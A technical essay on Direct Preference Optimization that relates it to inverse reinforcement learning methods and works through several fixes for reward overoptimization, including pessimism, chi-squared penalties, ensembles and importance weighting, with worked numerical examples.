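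Now suppose that each episode is a single decision and every action has its own feature. The reward is then one adjustable number per action, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reduces to behaviour cloning with a softmax. With two actions and an expert who always chooses A, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

This is exactly the DPO loss for one pair, with the gap between the two rewards in place of the margin. With a step size of 1, gradient descent brings the gap to about 7.6 after a thousand steps and 14.5 after a million.

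Demonstrations can also contain only one action per situation, just as preference data can contain only one label per pair. A robot with continuous sensor readings is almost never in the same situation twice, so the data don't show whether the expert would sometimes have acted differently.

An infinite reward gap does less harm in imitation learning if the expert is deterministic, because always choosing A is then the right policy and only the reward is wrong. In DPO, judges would often disagree about a pair that has a single label, so an infinite gap makes the policy wrong too. With more than two actions, softmax cloning also raises the demonstrated action's probability relative to all the others, while DPO raises the preferred response's probability only relative to the rejected one's.

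### IQ-Learn's inverse Bellman equation

Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward, and the inner loop finds the best policy for it. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with a search over a single $Q$ function. Stefano Ermon worked on both IQ-Learn and DPO.

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with an entropy weight of 1, the value of a situation under the best policy is $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Garg and colleagues rearrange this relation to solve for the reward:

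$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

This is the inverse soft Bellman equation. If an action has $Q = 3$ and leads to a state $s'$ whose two available actions have values 2 and 0, then $V(s') = \log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.13$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the implicit reward is $3 - 1.91 = 1.09$.

They prove that each $Q$ function corresponds to exactly one reward. $Q$ also determines the policy, which is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, so one network represents both reward and policy, as the language model does in DPO. When the episode ends after one action, there is no future value, so the reward equals $Q$. The policy is then proportional to $e^r$, which is the formula DPO starts from, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model.

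The training objective looks for a reward that separates the expert from the learner:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

Here $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi$ is a regularizer. Without $\psi$, doubling the reward doubles the difference between the first two terms, so the reward can grow without limit when the policy is fixed and differs from the expert. Garg and colleagues consider a hard limit on the reward's size, a limit on how sharply it can vary, and a penalty on its square. Each choice makes the learner minimize a different statistical distance from the expert. They use the squared penalty, which gives the $\chi^2$ divergence, on their more complex tasks.

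For a fixed policy and a suitable penalty weight, the best reward under the squared penalty is

$$r^*(s,a) = 2\left(1-\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right)$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ measure how often the learner and the expert take action $a$ in situation $s$. An action that the learner takes half as often as the expert gets a reward of 1, and one that it takes ten times as often gets −18. An action that the expert never takes gets minus infinity.

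The infinity remains because this penalty averages only over the expert's actions, so it doesn't penalize a very low reward for any other action. In the single-decision example with A and B, the best solution has $r(A) = 0$ and $r(B) = -\infty$. The penalty fixes the level of the reward but leaves the gap infinite. Garg and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. For continuous control, their implementation also applies the penalty to the learner's behaviour, which they say makes the $Q$ values more stable.

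IQ-Learn worked well in practice. With one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, while the expert scored 5,313. ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a $Q$ function, scored 645. Over whole episodes, IQ-Learn's implicit rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on the one-legged Hopper and 0.67 on the video game Pong.

One experiment comes closer to DPO's setting because it uses $\gamma = 0$, which makes every decision a separate one-step problem. With a single demonstration of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, training became unstable and the agent's returns fell sharply, while training with $\gamma = 0.99$ converged. Garg and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing information about how actions change the situation. A diverging gap might have contributed, but they don't report the size of the agent's implicit rewards in this test.

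### LS-IQ's bounded rewards

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analysed the penalty that IQ-Learn used in practice, which applies to an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's behaviour. It came out in March 2023, two months before DPO. Jan Peters, whose reward-weighted regression the DPO paper cites, is a co-author.

They give a direct explanation of the instability. The optimal reward reflects a divergence between the expert and the learner, and when the divergence has no upper limit, neither does the reward. With the mixture penalty, whose weight is $c$, the best reward for a fixed policy becomes

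$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the normalized frequencies of the expert's and the learner's choices. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. An action that the expert never takes now gets $-1/c$ instead of minus infinity.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that, apart from an entropy term, training under this penalty amounts to minimizing

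$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\big(r-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\big(r+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss pulls the implicit reward toward one constant on the expert's actions and toward another on the learner's. IPO later did something similar for DPO by pulling the change in log odds toward $1/(2\beta)$.

In the single-decision example, LS-IQ and IPO can give nearly the same policy. Suppose the expert always chooses A over B, with $c = 1$ and an entropy weight of 0.1. Solving the LS-IQ objective exactly gives a policy that chooses B 0.65% of the time, a gap of 5.03 in log odds. IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model has a target gap of 5, which gives B a probability of 0.67%. Both methods bound the advantage of the better action, so dividing it by the entropy or KL weight gives a finite gap. The gaps are this close because $c = 1$. Doubling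 $c$ roughly halves LS-IQ's gap, and IPO has no such parameter.

Bounded rewards didn't solve every problem. A $Q$ value adds up future rewards, so with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −2 and 2 imply $Q$ values between −200 and 200. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained three versions on Humanoid to see what kept the values in this range:

- With clipped target values and a correction for how episodes end, the agent learned the task.
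- With clipping but no correction, only some runs succeeded. The estimates for actions that ended an episode averaged between −2 and −6, when they should have been near −200.
- Without either, the $Q$ values exploded and performance varied widely, although some runs still did reasonably well.

The $Q$ values in the last version exploded, even though the reward targets were only 2 and −2, because the method builds value estimates from other estimates. DPO doesn't do this, so its diverging implicit rewards more closely resemble the infinite optimal reward under the expert-only penalty.

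Al-Hafez and colleagues gained more from another change, which improved performance significantly. They replaced the estimated future value on the expert's actions with the constant $Q_{\max} = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the reward target for the expert. They acknowledge that the replacement biases the method toward the expert's data and that they can justify it only intuitively.

### Inverse Preference Learning

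*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applied the inverse Bellman equation to preference comparisons in May 2023, the same month DPO appeared. Preference-based methods for robots usually fit a reward model, then train a policy and one or two value networks on its scores. Hejna and Sadigh removed the reward model and put the implicit reward $Q - \gamma V$ into the Bradley-Terry model, so the probability of preferring one segment of behaviour over another depends on the sum of the implicit rewards along each. They note that their method reduces to DPO in the one-step case, and they describe DPO as concurrent work.

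Fitting $Q$ to the comparisons alone gave poor results. Adding the same amount to every reward in two equally long segments does not change the Bradley-Terry preference probability, but it does change the $Q$ function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every $Q$ value. The usual training algorithms repeatedly improve the policy, which raises $Q$ until it reaches a maximum. If the implicit reward also keeps drifting upward, $Q$ may never reach one.

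Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a convex regularizer $\lambda\,\psi(r)$ to the preference loss. In practice they penalize the squared reward "to prevent unbounded reward values", citing IQ-Learn and LS-IQ. The regularizer makes the best reward unique, and they prove that the method converges to the optimal policy for that reward. On offline control benchmarks with real human feedback, their method was competitive with methods that fit large transformer reward models, and its results varied less between runs.

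Their stated reason for the penalty is drift in the overall level of the reward, not certainty about which segment wins. But the penalty also solves the certainty problem. Take one pair with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ and minimize

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\,(r_w^2+r_l^2)$$

Even when one option always wins, the best gap is 1.6 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.4 with $\lambda = 0.01$, and 5.2 with $\lambda = 0.001$. The penalty hardly changes the best gap when the preference is uncertain. For an option that wins 80% of the time, $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces it only from 1.39 to 1.31.

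DPO did not need this penalty to prevent drift. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so adding a constant to every log-probability would make it invalid. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al.) states this explicitly and lists it as an advantage of learning the policy directly. But normalization does not limit the gap between two responses' log-probabilities. The penalty had incidentally helped limit that gap, so replacing the penalty with normalization removed this protection.

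### Squared losses before and after DPO

The methods all use squares to keep a reward or a gap finite, but they apply them to different quantities and different data.

| Method | Quantity in the square | Target | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn, in theory | Reward of an action | 0 | Expert's behaviour |
| LS-IQ | Reward of an action | $1/c$ for the expert, $-1/c$ for the learner | Expert's and learner's behaviour |
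| Inverse Preference Learning | Reward of an action | 0 | Recorded behaviour |
| IPO | Change in log odds for a pair | $1/(2\beta)$ | Recorded pairs |
| ML-RDPO | Margin for a pair | Difference between two ratings | Recorded pairs |

The last method comes from Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They assume that each pair comes with ratings as well as a preference, and that the rating gap is a noisy measurement of the true reward gap. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss plus a squared term,

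$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(\Delta-m)^2}{2v}$$

where $m$ is the margin, $\Delta$ the rating gap and $v$ the variance of the noise. The structure resembles that of Inverse Preference Learning, with a logistic loss on the preference and a square that stops the margin from running away. But the square pulls the margin toward a measured value instead of pulling the rewards toward zero. If $\Delta = 2$ and $v = 1$, the best margin for a response that always wins is about 2.1.

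The ratings also help with estimating large reward gaps, which is hard to do from win rates near 100%. When rewards can range up to $R$, the standard bound on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to $Re^{2R}$, so raising $R$ from 2 to 5 makes it about a thousand times larger. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential factor. In their tests on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ML-RDPO had a higher average win rate than both DPO and IPO. It also used more information than DPO and IPO, so these tests don't isolate the benefit of a finite target.

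LS-IQ has a protection that IPO lacks, because its learner keeps acting during training and the penalty applies to whatever the learner does. If the policy moves toward an action that the expert never takes, that action soon appears in the loss with a target of $-1/c$. IPO uses only recorded pairs, so it has no such target for responses outside those pairs.

Squared losses with fixed targets were familiar in machine learning by 2023. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that their loss, apart from its entropy term, has the same form as the loss in least-squares generative adversarial networks, which Mao and colleagues published in 2017. They also cite Sikchi and colleagues' ranking method for imitation learning, which fits a reward to ranked targets by least squares. Harshit Sikchi later worked on Contrastive Preference Learning.

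### Who knew the earlier work?

*Contrastive Preference Learning* credits Ziebart's 2010 thesis with the relation between the optimal advantage and the policy, and cites *Inverse Preference Learning* on the problems caused by shifting rewards. Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh worked on both preference methods.

Bilal Piot, who co-wrote the IPO paper that proposed a finite target for DPO, had regularized implicit rewards nearly a decade earlier. *Boosted and Reward-Regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, which he and colleagues published in 2014, added a reward regularizer to behaviour cloning. *RIZE* (2025), an imitation method with adaptive regularization, traces the idea of representing rewards through $Q$ functions to that paper, and *IQ-Learn* credits a paper by Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin with an earlier inverse Bellman operator.

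IPO's derivation differs from LS-IQ's, however. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO's purpose as avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO's squared loss comes from maximizing a probability of winning, while LS-IQ's comes from a penalty on the reward in a game between expert and learner. The remedies are therefore similar but not identical, and a proof about one does not carry over to the other. The diverging gap is the same in the one-step case, but softmax cloning of a single choice between two actions is logistic regression. The one-step case is therefore a closer precedent for DPO's failure within reinforcement learning, but not an earlier one than statisticians had already found.

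## Does the KL penalty protect DPO as pessimism protects offline RL?

Any reward fitted to limited data has errors, even if it is finite, and a policy that maximizes it drifts toward responses whose reward is overestimated. Pessimism guards against this by lowering reward estimates that are based on little data. DPO has only the KL penalty, which depends on distance from the reference model rather than on the amount of data. It therefore penalizes some moves toward responses with little data too weakly, and it can penalize moves toward well-covered responses too strongly.

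### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that each give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The dataset holds 400 trials of action A, 60% of them successful, and four trials of action B, three of them successful. A greedy agent picks B, because 75% is more than 60%. A pessimistic agent subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each average and compares the results, which are called lower confidence bounds. With an allowance of two standard errors, the bound is 0.55 for A and 0.32 for B, so the agent picks A.

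B may be the better action. But an action that succeeds only half the time has a 31% chance of succeeding at least three times in four trials. If the dataset contained ten such actions, each tried four times, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded three or more times.

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the estimated reward of an action and $b(a)$ its allowance, and assume that every estimate is within its allowance of the truth. The pessimist picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat r - b$. For any other action $a^*$,

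$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

The pessimistic agent therefore falls short of $a^*$ by at most $2b(a^*)$, however poorly the data cover the other actions. For a greedy agent, the same steps give a bound of $b(a^*)$ plus the allowance of the action it picks, and greedy agents tend to pick actions with large errors.

If the data contain $n$ actions and a fraction $\mu(a^*)$ of them are $a^*$, the allowance is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\mu(a^*)}$. A pessimist can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, while a greedy agent needs data that cover every policy it might end up with. Jin et al. and Rashidinejad et al. published theories of this kind of pessimism for offline reinforcement learning in 2021. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan et al. (2024) call a guarantee that depends on the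 coverage of a single policy the field's gold standard.

### Pessimism for comparisons, before DPO

Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who had also worked on Rashidinejad's paper, applied this theory to preference data with Michael Jordan in January 2023, four months before DPO appeared. The three fitted a reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood, as RLHF does, and proved that a policy that maximizes the fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds.

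Suppose, for example, that people have compared response A with response B a thousand times, and response C with A only once. Even if C would beat A in only 20% of comparisons, it has a one-in-five chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the fitted reward ranks C highest, and a greedy policy writes C. More comparisons of A with B don't reduce that risk. A pessimistic method stays with A because one win is weak evidence. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the method has to judge each response against a baseline, here A.

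Their guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and Huang and colleagues point out that it can't be applied directly to large language models. They still take the negative result as a warning about PPO and DPO, since neither method lowers its reward estimates to account for uncertainty.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

*Direct Preference Optimization* ended with the question of what overoptimization would look like in a method without a separate reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured it for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimized a policy against the proxy.

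In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the corresponding experiment without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

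With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The runs with the weakest constraint did best after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so single results mean little. But the same pattern appeared across model sizes and again with a Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

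The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fits these results too. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Rafailov and colleagues put the win rate in place of the gold score. The formula itself shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they report that an ordinary quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

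They also found that neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted a model's win rate well, so engineers can't rely on either to decide when to stop training. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, although the implicit reward followed length more closely in smaller models and under tighter constraints.

Their explanation is the null-space argument from *Contrastive Preference Learning*. In a small test, a recurrent network chose paths through a tree and learned from one comparison between two paths. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that were in neither the comparison nor the earlier demonstrations, though the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

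This explains why the loss permits bad policies, but not why a smaller $\beta$ makes them more likely, since the null space is the same for every $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ does so because reaching a given margin then takes a larger change in log odds. The change is ten times as large with $\beta = 0.01$ as with $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves much more room for errors to spread through shared parameters.

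Rafailov and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, in which the model's scores for individual tokens act as $Q$ values and errors pass from unseen tokens to earlier ones, as in Q-learning. They cite work by Fujimoto and Kumar in support. But their experiments don't distinguish this mechanism from the first, and the DPO loss never uses one estimated value as the target for another.

### Why the logarithm is too weak

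Huang and colleagues explain the decline statistically. Let $z = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, and suppose the reference model generated the responses in the data. They measure coverage by $C^\pi$, the average of $z$ over the policy's responses, instead of by the largest value of $z$. If the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, its average error on the policy's responses can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so a good penalty should grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{C^\pi}$.

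The KL divergence is the average of $\log z$, so it can't exceed $\log C^\pi$. The table shows both quantities for a policy that always gives one particular response.

| Reference model's probability of the response | $C^\pi$ | Error can grow by a factor of | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 13.8 |

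From the second row to the third, the KL penalty doubles while the possible error grows more than thirtyfold. The alternative is the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which equals $C^\pi$ apart from a constant shift and scale. With a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$, the most that the policy can gain from errors in the reward is

$$\max_{C}\;\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C\big) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

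which is finite and shrinks as the data improve. If we replace $\beta C$ with $\beta\log C$, the expression has no maximum. In practice the limits on the reward itself cap the damage, but the KL penalty doesn't.

Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization ($\chi$PO), replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and limits the resulting margin to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward and the lowest is zero. The new function comes from penalizing the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences together. They keep the logarithm because a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, and the formula that turns a policy back into a reward then fails.

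Consider a response that is very rare under the reference model and has a reward 1 higher than all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies its probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the combined penalty, the factor is 8.8. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factors are about $10^{43}$ and 96.

For a set $\Pi$ of possible policies and $n$ comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a suitable $\beta$,

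$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $J$ is now the expected true reward without a penalty, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi^*$ is any policy we want to compete with, and $V$ bounds the implicit reward gaps. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears, as in the two-action example. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, they can still set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and get a slightly weaker guarantee, with $C^{\pi^*}$ outside the square root.

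### Four responses and a tie

They illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5, and a common poor one has a reward of 0. The other two are rare. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. With 100 comparisons, the reference model writes each rare response with probability 0.005, so there is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The fitted reward may then be high for the wrong one. The table shows the policies that result from this mistake with $\beta = 0.1$.

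| | Safe (0.5) | Best (1) | Overrated (0) | Poor (0) | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | under 0.01% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| $\chi$PO | 93% | 0.04% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward, but DPO ends up worse than the untrained model while $\chi$PO comes close to always giving the safe response. However, this comparison uses $\beta = 0.1$, which favors $\chi$PO. At $\beta = 0.22$, DPO's policy earns 0.42 and $\chi$PO's earns 0.38. With the best $\beta$ for each, DPO earns about 0.42 and $\chi$PO about 0.48.

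Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that tuning $\beta$ can't always fix DPO. In that construction, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for $\chi$PO. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons with $\chi$PO. At a rate of $1/\log n$, it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

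They also trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the win rates.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO, % wins | DPO, % wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the usual way to run DPO, the difference is within the noise. $\chi$PO's advantage is that it still works in settings where DPO fails. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger constraint, since at the same $\beta$ the $\chi$PO policy stays much closer to the reference model. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one Tang and colleagues made between online and offline training, would be more informative.

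The guarantee also rests on assumptions that real training may not meet. It requires the data to come from the reference model, and it requires a limit on the implicit reward gap between any two responses, even those nobody compared. The loss can enforce that limit only on recorded pairs. If both responses in a pair have become much less likely than they were under the reference model, both values of $z$ are near zero and $\phi(z)$ is almost equal to $\log z$, so the loss hardly differs from DPO's.

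The result also does not extend to preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form cycles, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy.

By this account, DPO overoptimizes for the same reason that greedy policies fail in offline reinforcement learning. In both settings, the errors of a fitted reward grow with the same coverage ratio, and a penalty proportional to that ratio limits them. Huang and colleagues cite Jin, Rashidinejad and Zhu for the theory, so this failure was already known in offline reinforcement learning.

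### A supervised loss as pessimism

Many engineers combine DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred responses simply because it works. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for it, starting from a game that produces pessimism without an explicit confidence bound. In this game, an adversary picks the reward after seeing the policy. It tries to make the policy score poorly against a baseline, but is penalized for choosing a reward that fits the comparisons poorly. The penalty leaves the adversary little freedom where the data are informative, but it can assign low rewards where they aren't, so the policy learns to avoid those responses.

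The game is hard to solve as stated. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, so that the adversary chooses first and the policy responds. For a given reward $r$, the best value of the penalized objective is $\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normalizing constant from DPO's derivation. The adversary's choice then comes down to minimizing

$$\alpha\,\big(\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[r]\big) + \text{loss on the comparisons}$$

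where $\alpha$ weights the game against the data. Substituting DPO's formula $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ cancels the two $\log Z$ terms. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$-\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[\log\pi(y|x)] + \text{DPO loss}$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses. If the preferred responses are the baseline, the result is the recipe engineers already used.

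Liu and colleagues adapt the three-response case from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. DPO's loss allows a policy that gives the unseen response half the time. With the supervised term added, the only optimal policy always gives the preferred response. They observe that $\beta$ changes only the strength of DPO's push on each pair, while the supervised term changes its direction. In their experiments with two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, adding the supervised term gave better results than DPO alone on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

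With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model, the expression in the first bracket is Kumar's penalty from conservative Q-learning, up to a constant, with a reward in place of $Q$. In the one-step case, the supervised term therefore acts on DPO's implicit reward in the same way that Kumar's penalty acts on estimated values. Liu and colleagues describe their techniques as new, and their review of related offline work cites Jin and Rashidinejad but not conservative Q-learning.

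Their proof has a gap in practice, as Huang and colleagues point out. Reversing the order of the game is valid only if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. In the example with two rare responses, if the set contains only the two candidate rewards, the policy must commit to one of them. The supervised term doesn't help it choose, because the reference model writes both rare responses equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, a wrong guess still gives an expected reward of 0.20. If the set also contained the average of the two rewards, each rare response would seem to be worth 0.5, the policy would give the safe response 97% of the time, and the expected reward would be almost 0.50.

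The rewards a neural network can represent don't form a convex set, so the guarantee doesn't cover language models. But a large network can probably approximate the average of two rewards, and a set of only two rewards is the hardest case for the method. So I read the counterexample more as exposing a flaw in the proof than as evidence that the supervised term fails.

### Importance weights

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from what happens to the penalty during training. When the change $h$ in a pair's log odds is small, the DPO loss is approximately

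$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term rewards a correct ranking, and the squared term pulls the policy back toward the reference model. If the current policy had generated the responses, the average gradient of $h^2/2$ would be proportional to the gradient of the true KL penalty. In offline DPO the responses come from another source, so this holds only near the start of training. In a four-action test, the two gradients agreed closely when $\beta$ was large but could point in opposing directions when $\beta$ was small enough.

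The remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by $z_w z_l$, the product of the two responses' probability ratios. This is importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution so that its averages match another's. The weighted loss equals online DPO's loss in expectation and requires no new samples. Products over hundreds of tokens can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights. They report that their method beat other regularized methods, especially with a small $\beta$.

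The weights also limit how far training pushes each pair. If training has made a rejected response $e^{20}$ times less likely and left the preferred one unchanged, the pair's weight is about two billionths, so the pair has almost no influence on the model. This should prevent the runaway margins that DPO produces when one response always wins. But the weights provide no information about responses outside the data. If the policy has already moved to such responses, all the recorded pairs have tiny weights and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back. The proof avoids this problem by averaging over every response the reference model could write, but no finite dataset contains them all.

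### Agreement among several policies

All of these guarantees require some knowledge of where the data came from. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the responses, and Liu and colleagues need a baseline that the data cover. A public dataset may meet neither condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

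Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement as their measure of uncertainty. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into several equal parts.
2. Train a separate small adapter on each part, with a slightly modified DPO loss that settles for smaller margins.
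3. Put the adapters' probabilities on a common scale, take the lowest one for each response, and rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose two adapters give three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The lower probabilities for the three responses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. The first response gains because both adapters give it a high probability, while the others lose because only one does. The rescaled distribution is the best policy for a worst-case implicit reward, so the ensemble serves as the lower confidence bound.

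PEPO can't list every possible response, so it samples one from an adapter and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the other adapters agree. In this example, it accepts 65% of the samples. Long responses give the adapters more chances to disagree, so the acceptance rate may be very low. Barla and colleagues therefore also use a token-by-token approximation.

PEPO has a proven guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy and requires no assumptions about the source of the data, but it holds only for the tabular case. In experiments with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion, PEPO consistently improved on DPO. My main doubt is whether the adapters are independent enough. They learn from separate data but share the same underlying model, so an unseen response that the model tends to favour may gain probability in all of them. The adapters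 would then agree on that response even though no data supports it.

### When the reference model is poor

The KL penalty can also be too strong. It protects the policy from overrated responses by penalizing large increases over the reference model's probabilities, but it does this even when a response is known to be good. Suppose that a better model has written an excellent response, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. We know from a thousand judgments that its reward is 1 higher than that of anything the reference model usually writes. The uncertainty is small, so a pessimistic method would choose this response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty writes it only 2.2% of the time. Under $\chi$PO's combined penalty, the best policy writes it about once in 110,000 times.

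Distance from the reference model indicates uncertainty only if the reference model generated the data. Even then, the guarantee is only that the learned policy will match the best policy the data cover, which may be a low standard if the data are poor.

Offline reinforcement learning had the same difficulty. The 2019 benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues suggested that keeping the agent close to the behaviour policy was safe but left little room to improve on that policy. Conservative Q-learning was less restrictive because it didn't tie the agent to the behaviour policy. For language models, the benefits that Tajwar and colleagues measured were largest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model, which is where staying close to it limits improvement most.

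The curves that Rafailov and colleagues measured show the same drawback in their rising half. The most tightly constrained policies stopped short of the peak, and Rafailov and colleagues accept that reaching the best policy may require some movement outside the data. Lowering $\beta$ allows that movement, but it loosens the constraint equally for responses whose rewards are well established and responses whose rewards are guesses.

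## Why does the probability of the preferred response fall?

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities in a pair, so the loss can improve while both probabilities fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from a run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows the log-probabilities of whole responses, averaged over the pairs.

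| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61 units on average, while that of the rejected ones fell by 178. These figures come from a thousand passes over 100 pairs, which is far more training than usual, but the same pattern appears in ordinary runs.

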